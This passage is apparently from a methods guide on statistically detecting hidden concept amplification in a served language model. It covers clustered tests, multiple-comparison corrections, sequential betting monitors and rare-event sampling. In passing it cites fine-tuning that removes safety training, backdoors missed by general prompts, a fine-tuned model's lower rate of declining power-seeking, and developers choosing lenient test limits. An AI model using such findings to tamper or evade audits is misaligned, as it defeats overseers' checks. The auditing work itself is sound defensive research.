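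Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect on standard benchmarks, where several questions share a passage of text or are translations of one another. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which gives a design effect of more than nine when squared. The ratio was 1.88 on a multilingual mathematics test and only 1.10 on another reading test.

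The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number. If d_j is the served model's share of hits on prompt j minus the reference model's, and d̄ is the average over J prompts, then

$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{J} (d_j - \bar d)^2}$$

This formula gives 0.35 percentage points in the clustered arrangement, compared with 0.21 from the naive formula, and z is again 1.4. There is no need to estimate ρ separately, because any correlation among the ten responses already affects the spread of the d_j.

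### What pairing removes

Subtracting prompt by prompt also removes variation that both models share. Suppose the same 39 hits all come from twelve prompts that the screening missed. On those prompts, the reference model mentions a lighthouse 10% of the time and the served model 22.5%, and neither model mentions one on any other prompt. The expected counts are again 12 and 27. If the auditor computes a clustered standard error for each model separately and combines them as if the models had answered different prompts, z is about 1.5. With the paired formula it is about 2.1, because luck in drawing those twelve prompts raises or lowers both models' rates together.

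Miller gives the general relation. If x_S and x_R are the two models' true rates on a randomly drawn prompt, pairing lowers the variance by twice their covariance divided by the number of prompts:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_S, x_R)}{J}$$

Pairing the two models' results by prompt removes about half the variance in the twelve-prompt example. It helps little if the natural rate is nearly the same on every prompt, because the models then share little variation, but it requires no extra data when both have answered the same battery.

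### Permutation and bootstrap

The paired z still relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when most of the d_j are zero. A permutation test avoids it. If the models behave alike, the labels "served" and "reference" are interchangeable on every prompt, so the auditor can exchange them at random and see how large a difference arises by chance:

1. Add up the served model's hits minus the reference model's over all prompts. Here the total is 15.
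2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the two models' complete sets of ten responses.
3. Compute the total again and store it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the stored totals of 15 or more, add one, and divide by B + 1. The result is the one-sided p-value.

If the 39 hits fall on 39 different prompts, step 2 uses one coin toss per hit, and the test is the exact test above, with p = 0.012. In the clustered arrangement, one toss moves six hits together and two others move five each, and p rises to about 0.10.

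To get an interval, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples prompts:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all twenty responses to each drawn prompt, and compute the difference between the models' rates.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

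For the clustered arrangement, the interval is roughly −0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), an open library for comparing models, resamples whole groups in this way, and Kaplan does the same with sets of six paraphrases of one question. Bowyer and colleagues found the bootstrap unreliable on small samples, and it is just as unreliable when only a few prompts contain hits. In that case, the permutation test's p-value is safer to report.

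Swapping whole prompts tests whether the rate has risen on prompts of this kind in general. An auditor who wants to know only whether the two systems differ at all can instead shuffle the twenty responses within each prompt. An unchanged model is unlikely to mention a lighthouse in six of one set of ten responses and in none of the other set, and this shuffle gives a p-value of about 0.009 in the clustered arrangement. The responses are therefore good evidence that something has changed on at least a few prompts, but weak evidence of a general rise. The sensible next step is to read those three prompts and then write more like them.

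Kaplan also checked the whole procedure by comparing models with themselves. Each of 40 set-ups answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance. An auditor can run this check with little extra work by splitting the reference model's responses into two sets and running the full analysis on them. However, the check doesn't cover every source of variation. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of one unmodified model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 percentage points, far more than the rise in the lighthouse example.

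### When a regression model helps

Mixed-effects logistic regression handles unequal numbers of responses, several models and several settings at once. For response i to prompt j, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{hit}_{ij})}{1 - P(\text{hit}_{ij})} = \mu + \beta\, s_{ij} + u_j + v_j\, s_{ij}$$

Here s_ij is 1 for the served model and 0 for the reference model, u_j lets lighthouses appear more often on some prompts than others, and v_j lets the effect of the served model differ between prompts. The auditor wants to estimate e^β, the odds ratio on a typical prompt, which is close to the ratio of rates for a rare concept. The auditor can add terms for the system prompt, the language or the type of task. Leaving out v_j would bring back the original error, because the statistical model would assume the same proportional rise on every prompt.

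*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models as a model-based generalisation of Miller's clustered standard errors. The two can disagree when some groups of questions are much more alike than others, because the mixed model fits one variance to all groups while Miller's formula works directly from the data. When hits are rare, most prompts have none from either model, so a few prompts determine the estimates of both variances. If one model has no hits at all, the estimate of β diverges to infinity. For one concept, two models and a balanced battery, the permutation test is simpler and makes fewer assumptions. The regression is more useful when a rate depends on several conditions, such as five personalities in three languages.

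### Five hundred concepts at once

A p-value of 0.012 is fairly strong evidence if the auditor set out to test only lighthouses, but it is no evidence if the auditor screened 500 concepts and picked the one with the smallest p-value. Among 500 concepts about as common as lighthouses whose rates have not changed, six on average would have a p-value this small or smaller, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

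Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 500 tests at an overall level of 5%, each p-value must be below 0.0001. The served model would need at least 32 of 39 hits to pass, a ratio of at least 4.6. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, no matter how the concepts are related, but it misses most mild amplifications. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/500, the next against 0.05/499, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

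The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the expected share of false alarms among the reported concepts. An auditor who can tolerate a share q of 10% does the following:

1. Sort the M p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th with kq/M.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and report the first k concepts.

With M = 500 and q = 0.1, the limits rise in steps of 0.0002. The p-values below are invented.

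| Rank | Smallest p-values | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported | Passes Bonferroni (0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00030 | 0.0004 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.00065 | 0.0006 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.00070 | 0.0008 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.0010 | No | No |

The third concept misses its limit but is still included because the fourth meets its limit. The lighthouse result of 0.012 would pass only if at least 59 other concepts had p-values as small. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively related ones, such as when mentions of ships and lighthouses rise together. The procedure suits a search whose results someone will check again, while Bonferroni or Holm is better suited to a public accusation.

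M must include every concept the auditor examined, including those left out of the report. For this reason, *evalci* applies either Holm's or Benjamini and Hochberg's correction across all comparisons, not just those a user might choose to show. An auditor may discard concepts beforehand if they have too few total hits to pass the Bonferroni limit. With 13 hits, for example, even a split of 13 to 0 has a p-value of 0.00012, which is too large to pass. This reduces M fairly because the auditor chooses which concepts to drop by their combined count, without looking at how the hits divide between the models.

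These corrections account for chance but not for the ordinary differences in vocabulary between competing models, which give many innocent concepts small p-values. The placebo concepts of the previous section can serve here as an empirical null, a distribution of results that the auditor observes instead of deriving it from theory. Suppose the z values of 200 placebos centre on zero with a standard deviation of 1.6, where chance alone would give 1. The lighthouse's 2.4 is then only 1.5 placebo standard deviations above the middle. The auditor can also use ranks:

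$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebos with } z \text{ at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of placebos}}$$

With 39 placebos, the p-value can't go below 1/40. To meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0001, the auditor would need 9,999 placebos, so the method is more useful for testing a single concept the auditor already suspects than for searching through many.

### Finding a concept nobody has named

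Sometimes users say only that a model has become strange, so the auditor has to find the concept and then test it on different evidence. The usual solution is to split the battery at random, search the responses to 150 prompts, write down the few best candidates, and test only those on the other 150. The split must be by prompt, because if responses to the same prompt went into both halves, a quirk of three prompts could turn up in the search and then appear to be confirmed by the test.

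In Kaplan's study, an effect found by searching shrank when it was retested. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and the main study retested the two with the clearest shifts, using newly written questions. For the first, self-interest, the rate of well-behaved answers fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run but by 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because a search favours concepts whose effects chance has exaggerated. The overall score across all seven behaviours did not move in the preliminary run, so an auditor who tracked only the average would have missed the shifts in individual behaviours.

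Splitting also halves the data available for the test. If the lighthouse rate truly rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, the second half would give about 6 hits against 13, for a p-value of 0.08. After a search, collecting fresh responses to new prompts is usually better than relying on the held-out half.

**Ranking words.** A simple search counts every word in both sets of responses. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared ways of ranking the results, using speeches on abortion by Democratic and Republican US senators. As with the excess words in biomedical abstracts, differences in proportions favoured common words such as "the", and ratios of odds favoured rare ones such as "bankruptcy". The paper's solution smooths the log-odds ratio with a prior and divides it by its standard error. In the notation of the lighthouse audit, y is a word's count, n the total number of words,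 α_w the prior count for the word and α_0 the sum of all prior counts:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^S + \alpha_w}{n^S + \alpha_0 - y_w^S - \alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^R + \alpha_w}{n^R + \alpha_0 - y_w^R - \alpha_w}$$

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_w^S + \alpha_w} + \frac{1}{y_w^R + \alpha_w}}}$$

With an informative Dirichlet prior, α_w is proportional to the word's frequency in a larger body of similar text. For the senators, that text was their speeches on all topics. The prior pulls the estimate for every word towards equal use by both sides until the data outweigh it. The invented example below assumes 900,000 words from each model and a prior equivalent to about 230,000 words.

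| Word | Served | Reference | Prior count | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 45,300 | 45,000 | 11,500 | 1.01 | 0.9 |
| lighthouse | 27 | 12 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.1 |
| astrolabe | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 1.1 |

Ranking words by the difference in counts would put "the" first, and ranking by the ratio would put "astrolabe" first, but ranking by z puts "lighthouse" first. The z values are good for ranking but not for testing, because they treat every word as independent, so a single sea story could again dominate the result. Counting the responses that mention a word, instead of the mentions themselves, avoids this problem, although the responses are still clustered by prompt.

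**Comparing features.** To find ideas that a model expresses in many different words, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, search with an autoencoder's features. They pass every response through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features activate anywhere in it. The method then works on any system that returns text:

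1. For each feature, compute the share of responses in which it activates, and subtract one model's share from the other's.
2. Keep the 200 features with the largest differences, as long as they exceed 3 percentage points.
3. Have a language model write new labels for these features from examples, then merge them into at most ten hypotheses.
4. Have a judge check each hypothesis against every response.

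This work found that Grok-4 asked for clarification far more often than the other frontier models tested on 1,000 chat prompts. It also compared LLaVA-Next, which handles images as well as text, with Vicuna, the model from which its language part was fine-tuned. Stray phrases with words such as "nobody" were 8.6 percentage points more common in LLaVA-Next. In one example, LLaVA-Next declines a request for sexual talk and then adds "nobody likes a dirty talker". This is close to concept intrusion, and finding it did not require suspecting the word beforehand.

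The comparison methods asked a language model to describe the differences between pairs of responses and then summarised or clustered its descriptions. The autoencoder's hypotheses showed larger judge-verified differences on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The advantage was clearest when one model faced many others. In comparisons of just two sets of responses, which is the auditor's usual case, the autoencoder's hypotheses together covered about as many distinctive responses as the baselines' or slightly fewer. On sets with known differences, the results were mixed:

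| Similarity to the known difference (0 to 1) | Autoencoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Film descriptions by genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Answers rewritten in another tone | 0.80 | 0.78 |

As published, the method would miss the lighthouse, because a rise of 0.5 points is well below its 3-point threshold. Lowering the threshold would flag thousands of features that differ by chance. An auditor looking for a mild amplification could instead rank the features by z and test the top 20 on fresh prompts, correcting for 20 tests instead of 61,500. That might work, but the published results don't show whether it does for effects this small.

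An intrusion may also depend on the kind of prompt. Jiang and colleagues searched the training data of Tülu 3 for features of prompts and responses that occur together, and found that responses to maths problems often included the sentence "I hope it is correct". When they tested the trained model on new prompts, it had learned this habit and also used the sentence in answers to some coding questions. Comparing only overall shares could miss such a pattern if few prompts in the battery trigger it.

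In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders are most useful for this kind of search, while simpler methods are usually better at detecting or steering a concept that has already been named. This agrees with the earlier comparison of detectors, where a feature chosen by its label did worst. The auditor should therefore confirm the result of the search with a word list or a judge.

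### A rise that matters

With enough responses, an auditor can detect differences too small to matter. If the reference rate were 0.40% and the served rate 0.42%, three million responses from each model would give a z of nearly 4, though the difference is only one extra mention per 5,000 answers. Before collecting data, the auditor should therefore write down the smallest excess of interest, Δ, and the reason for choosing it. If the concern is annoyance to users, one extra mention per 100 answers might be a sensible limit. If the concern is tampering, even a small excess could matter, and a limit on the ratio of the two rates may be more suitable.

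The auditor needs the same limit, Δ, to declare a model clean. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the rate is unchanged, because a small or badly clustered sample would give the same result. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and the data must reject both possibilities, each at the 5% level. To run the test, the auditor checks whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. If only a rise matters, it is enough for the upper end to be below Δ.

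In the lighthouse example, with Δ at 1 percentage point, the result depends on how the hits cluster across prompts. If the 39 hits fall on different prompts, the 90% interval is about 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the rate has risen, but by less than the auditor had decided matters. If three prompts supply most of the excess, the interval is about −0.1 to 1.1 points. The auditor can then claim neither that the rate has risen nor that the model is clean, and should report that the test was inconclusive.

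Suppose the served model has 13 hits and the reference model has 12, all on different prompts. The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.2 to 0.3 points, so the model passes with Δ at 0.5. But the interval for the ratio extends to about 2.3, so the rate could have doubled. For a rare concept, a limit on the difference is much easier to meet than a limit on the ratio. A developer who wants the model to pass therefore has an obvious reason to choose the difference, so the auditor must fix both the scale and the limit in advance. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval and leaves readers to judge it against a reference of 5 percentage points, which the paper acknowledges was not fixed before the measurements.

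A finding of no meaningful difference also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and measured how often it declined to seek more power or resources than it needed. When the model reasoned before answering, the rate was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. That result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate was 30 points lower.

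## How many responses are needed, and how to check the sensitivity

The lighthouse auditor collected 3,000 responses from each model. If the true rates are 0.4% and 0.9%, a two-sided test at the 5% level will miss the increase about one time in three, even if all the responses are independent. The auditor could have calculated this before collecting them. A more direct check is to amplify the lighthouse concept in an open model and measure how often the procedure detects the increase.

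### The sample-size formula

Let p be the natural rate and rp the served model's rate, so that r is the ratio between them. With n independent responses from each model, the difference between the two estimated rates has a standard error of about √((1 + r)p/n). The test reports a change when the estimated difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of audits, the true difference, (r − 1)p, has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

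$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(1+r)}{(r-1)^2\,p}$$

The table shows the responses needed from each model. It keeps some small terms that the formula drops, which lowers the 1% column slightly.

| Ratio | Natural rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Expected hits, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7,700 | 78,300 | 784,000 | 196 |
| 2 | 2,300 | 23,500 | 235,000 | 71 |
| 3 | 760 | 7,800 | 78,400 | 31 |
| 5 | 280 | 2,900 | 29,400 | 18 |
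| 10 | 97 | 1,060 | 10,600 | 12 |

The last column is nearly the same for all three natural rates because detecting a doubling takes about 70 hits whether the concept is common or rare. A rare concept needs more responses only because fewer of them are hits. At the price Hamilton and Mimno paid for stories from small models, the 470,000 responses needed to detect a doubling at 0.01% would cost about $4,200. Prompts close to the concept raise p, so they need far smaller samples.

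For the lighthouse rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, the formula gives about 4,050 responses from each model. Several choices from earlier in the audit change that number:

- The exact test is a little stricter than the normal approximation and needs roughly a tenth more.
- A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer.
- Bonferroni's correction for 500 concepts nearly triples the number.
- The generous judge with a 2% false-positive rate raises it to about 20,300 unless somebody checks the hits by hand.
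- A design effect of 2.8 raises it to about 11,300.

If responses from the reference model are almost free, the auditor can collect a very large number of them. The term 1 + r then becomes r, and detecting a doubling takes a third fewer responses from the served model.

### When no response contains the concept

An auditor who finds no lighthouse in n responses can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For zero hits in 3,000 responses, that limit is 0.1%.

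That limit may be too high to rule out a large increase. If the natural rate is 0.01%, a rate of 0.1% would be a tenfold rise, and zero hits in 3,000 responses can barely exclude it. A detector with 60% sensitivity raises the limit to 0.17%. The rule also assumes that responses are independent. In the worst case, all ten responses to each prompt would agree, and the auditor would have only 300 independent observations and a limit of 1%.

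By the same calculation, if a concept appears in a fraction p of responses, an auditor needs about 3/p responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate of 0.01%, that is about 30,000 responses.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

For a fixed total number of responses, using more prompts is always at least as good as collecting more responses per prompt. The table shows how many independent responses 3,000 responses are equivalent to, for two values of the within-prompt correlation ρ.

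| Prompts × responses | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 × 3 | 2,885 | 2,143 |
| 300 × 10 | 2,542 | 1,071 |
| 100 × 30 | 1,899 | 441 |
| 30 × 100 | 1,007 | 144 |

With 300 prompts and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 300/0.2 = 1,500 independent responses, however many responses the auditor collects.

But new prompts aren't free, because each one needs screening. If adding a prompt costs as much as c pairs of responses (one from each model), the best number of responses per prompt from each model is

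$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

Screening a lighthouse prompt takes 20 responses from the reference model, which cost about as much as ten pairs. The best number of responses per prompt, m, is about 6 when ρ = 0.2 and about 22 when ρ = 0.02. Small departures from the best m make little difference. For the cost of the original battery, the auditor could have used 375 prompts with six responses each, worth 1,125 independent responses instead of 1,071. Using one response per prompt would have yielded only 545 for the same cost. Because an auditor rarely knows ρ in advance, ten responses per prompt is a reasonable compromise between these cases.

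### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A single audit applies only to the version of the model tested, so a regulator or developer may want to keep checking. Suppose an auditor tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level. If the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Adding new responses to the old ones and retesting the total helps, but the chance of a false alarm is still about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, and it keeps rising with further testing.

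Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a test that remains valid no matter when or how often the auditor looks. They treat the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that the two models behave alike. The gambler starts with $1, and the test works as follows:

1. Send a new prompt to both models.
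2. Score each response from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts to tell the models apart.
4. Multiply the gambler's wealth by the betting score

$$S = \frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise retrain φ and go on.

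With α = 0.05, the gambler has to reach $20. The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot become negative. If the models behave alike, the betting score averages at most 1, so no strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20.

For a concept that is either present or absent, with ε at zero, each pair of responses multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ if only the served model mentions a lighthouse, by 1 − λ if only the reference model does, and by 1 otherwise. If the auditor fixes λ at 0.4 and the 39 lighthouse hits (27 from the served model, 12 from the reference) fall on different prompts, the final wealth is 1.4²⁷ × 0.6¹² ≈ $19, just short of the $20 threshold. The exact test on the same counts gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012, so being able to check the results at any time makes the betting test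 somewhat less sensitive. At true rates of 0.9% and 0.4%, it would need about 3,000 pairs of responses on average to reach $20, and more if the network had to learn the right λ from the data.

Richter and colleagues report much smaller numbers. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning, and tested whether toxicity had changed. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples. In a translation test, 100 samples were enough to distinguish Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs. But these changes were large. Aya's average translation score was 0.297, against 0.168 for Llama 3. Toxicity and translation scores also provide some information on every prompt, whereas about 99% of lighthouse pairs contain no hit and leave the wealth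 unchanged. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that general prompts never trigger.

### Tolerating small changes

The divisor e^ε lets the models differ slightly without the test flagging a difference. To choose ε, Richter and colleagues measured the distance between two harmless variants, defined as the largest average difference in φ that the network could find. For toxicity, Llama 3 with altered sampling settings was 0.0038 from the original. With ε set to this value, the test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, using up to 4,000 samples.

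For a rare concept, even this tolerance is too large. It reduces the gambler's wealth by 0.38% per pair of responses, while the best possible bets on a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% add only about 0.1% per pair. The wealth would therefore shrink, and it would start to grow only if the served rate reached about 1.6%.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) instead includes the tolerance in the bet. It multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where Z is an estimate of the change from one labelled prompt and δ is the largest change to ignore. If Z is the served model's hit minus the reference model's, and δ is 0.1 percentage points, detecting the lighthouse rise would take about 4,700 pairs on average.

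The paper also reduces the amount of labelling. It starts from cheap predictions for all prompts and corrects them with labels for a few:

$$Z = \mu + \frac{Y - m(X)}{s(X)}$$

Here m(X) is the prediction for prompt X, μ is the average prediction, Y is the true label, and s(X) is the ratio of X's chance of being sampled to its chance under uniform sampling. In a lighthouse audit, a judge could supply the predictions and a person the labels. The person would mostly label prompts where the judge is likely to be wrong, and dividing by s(X) keeps this uneven sampling from biasing the estimate.

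### When the date of the change is unknown

A gambler who starts betting long before the served rate rises will have little money left when it does. With λ = 0.4 and both rates at 0.4%, 10,000 pairs of responses typically reduce $1 to a tenth of a cent. If the served rate then rises to 0.9%, detection takes about 10,000 more pairs instead of 3,000.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a remedy in which the auditor starts a new game with a fresh $1 at every step, so that some game always begins close to the change. This weakens the guarantee. If the auditor adds up the games, the expected total after 1,000 steps is $1,000 even when nothing has changed, so a threshold of $20 would be useless. The auditor has to set a much higher threshold and state how long the monitor runs on average before a false alarm, as well as the average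 delay in detecting a real change.

Betting can also work without a reference model. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses it to test whether a system's risk stays within a fixed level. An auditor could set a level of, say, 1% for lighthouse mentions, but this would test only whether the rate is too high for users, not whether somebody has raised it.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting words

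If the interface returns token probabilities, the auditor can avoid most of this sampling. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the auditor can query each model once instead of sampling 29,400 responses.

A practical version uses about 200 sentence openings, such as "We agreed to meet at the old". The auditor gives each opening to both models as the start of their own answer, records the probability that the next word is "lighthouse", and compares the two models' log probabilities for each opening. If a model splits the word into "light" and "house", the auditor multiplies the probability of "light" by the probability of "house" after it. The openings need the same screening as prompts, because "lighthouse" is a natural next word after some of them, such as "The ships steered by the".

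*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a reason to track several words instead of one. In its theory, as steering strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, while the probability of a few words keeps rising. The probability of "lighthouse" might already have passed its peak, so adding up the probabilities of "lighthouse", "beacon" and "keeper" is safer than tracking "lighthouse" alone.

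Many interfaces list only the most likely tokens, and a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually not be among them.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Very low rates can matter when a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. They estimate that plain sampling requires about a million responses to one prompt to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000.

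Importance sampling needs far fewer, because the auditor samples from a different model that produces the output more often, and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given query. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and sample from the copy. For a concept, the copy would be one steered towards lighthouses, and the estimate is

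$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here h is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, P(y) is the probability that the original model writes the whole response y, and Q(y) is the probability that the steered copy does. A lighthouse story that the copy writes 2,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/2,000 of a hit.

The saving depends on how much these weights vary. Suppose the original mentions lighthouses in 0.01% of responses and the copy in 20%. If every hit had the same weight, 1,000 responses from the copy would be as informative as 2.5 million from the original. But each weight is a product over hundreds of tokens, so the weights can vary widely. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the 1,000 responses are only as informative as about 37,000 from the original. A single hit can dominate the estimate if the copy rarely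 writes it but the original writes it comparatively often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for copies that make the event more frequent but barely change the mix of ways it happens. One of its methods keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains small offsets to its activations.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, with no steered copy, but give more of the budget to promising beginnings. Suppose their method has started 100 stories about two strangers in a lift, each with a weight of 0.01, and after 50 tokens two of them mention the sea. The method sorts the stories into a sea group with a total weight of 0.02 and another group with 0.98, and gives each group 50 places. It copies the two sea beginnings until they fill their 50 places, each with a weight of 0.0004. Every copy then continues at random. If five of these copies end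 up with a lighthouse and no other story does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

The estimate is unbiased however the stories are grouped, but poor groups lose the advantage over plain sampling. Liu and colleagues group stories by the model's internal representations and report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on several safety tasks. They can also reuse the same responses if the definition of the event changes, for example if an auditor later decides to count beacons too.

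In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a given token is the most likely next one across random inputs, in models of one, two and four layers. These events are still rarer, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their method splits the event into stages, so that six stages with a probability of 10% each give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Some methods that search for inputs that produce the event often found none and returned zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for a clean result.

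| Method | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Text | Intrusion rate over a battery |
| Reading token probabilities | Probabilities of chosen tokens | Chance of a word at a fixed position |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuing partial responses, plus activations for grouping | Rate on one prompt |
| Importance sampling from a steered copy | Weights, or activations and full response probabilities | Rate on one prompt |
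| Splitting in activation space | Activations | Chance that one token comes out on top |

Most outside auditors can't use the last three methods on a served model, and someone with full access could inspect the suspected feature directly. The methods are more useful for measuring a very low natural rate on an open reference model, or for a developer who wants to know how often users will encounter a known quirk.

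### Steering a model on purpose

The sample-size formula assumes independent responses and a perfect detector. An auditor can find out what the whole procedure can detect by testing it on a model with a known amplification.

The first step is to make a lighthouse direction. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write pairs of matched stories, one for a concept and one for its opposite, then subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. This was done for 1,036 pairs of concepts at about $0.48 a pair. With eight stories on each side, two independently made directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, but with 128 it was above 0.9. A lighthouse has no opposite, but stories that differ only in having a windmill instead would work.

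They also scale the push so that strengths are comparable across layers and models:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here v̂ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and n̄ is the typical length of the activations at that layer. A strength of α = 0.1 therefore moves the activations by a tenth of their typical length.

The calibration then goes as follows:

1. A colleague steers an open model at several strengths, including zero, and generates perhaps 100 responses to every prompt in the battery at each strength.
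2. The colleague replaces the strengths with random codes.
3. The auditor applies the frozen detector and hand-check to each coded set without knowing its strength.
4. For each set, the auditor draws many audits of the planned size, for example 300 prompts with replacement and ten responses to each, and runs the planned test against a separate unsteered set.
5. The colleague reveals the codes, and the auditor plots the share of audits that reported a rise against the strength.

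The plot should start near the test's false-alarm rate and climb towards 100%. For 3,000 independent responses from each model and a natural rate of 0.4%, the theoretical values are:

| Rate under steering | Audits that detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (no steering) | 5% |
| 0.6% | 20% |
| 0.8% | 52% |
| 0.9% | 67% |
| 1.2% | 94% |

If the procedure detects a rate of 1.2% in only 60% of audits, clustering or a weak detector is probably why it misses the rest. The auditor should plot the share of audits that detect the concept against the measured rate as well as against strength. The auditor can infer little about any setting inside a commercial model from a strength of 0.1 in an open 8-billion-parameter model, but the ability to detect a rise from 0.4% to 1.2% should carry over if the responses are similar in length and style.

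### How the concept's presence grows with strength

Published curves help in choosing which strengths to test. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* steered models towards concepts such as joy, depression and evil, sampled 32 completions for 12 prompts at each strength, and had a judge mark whether the concept was present. The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. There were exceptions at some layers, where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent.

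Mild amplification lies in the flat part at the start of the curve, which is less flat than it looks. If each step in strength doubles the odds of a mention, a natural rate of 0.4% becomes 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.0% and then 11.4%. Even with 384 responses at each strength, the expected number of hits at the first three rates is only 1.5, 3 and 6, so a plot would show almost nothing while the rate quadrupled. An auditor should therefore space the strengths closely at the low end and plot the rate on a logarithmic scale.

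A drop in the quality of the model's writing won't reveal mild steering either. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that the loss in next-word prediction grows with the square of the steering strength at low strengths, so a tenth of the strength causes about a hundredth of the loss.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured the effect on word choice in Qwen3-8B. For each of 20 concept pairs, they picked the 20 words most typical of the concept's stories and counted them in the model's responses. The last column below is a calculation, not their result, and shows how many responses an auditor would need from each model if a concept's natural rate of 0.4% rose in the same proportion.

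| Strength α | Share of concept words | Ratio to unsteered | Responses needed at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.21 | 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.51 | 18,700 |
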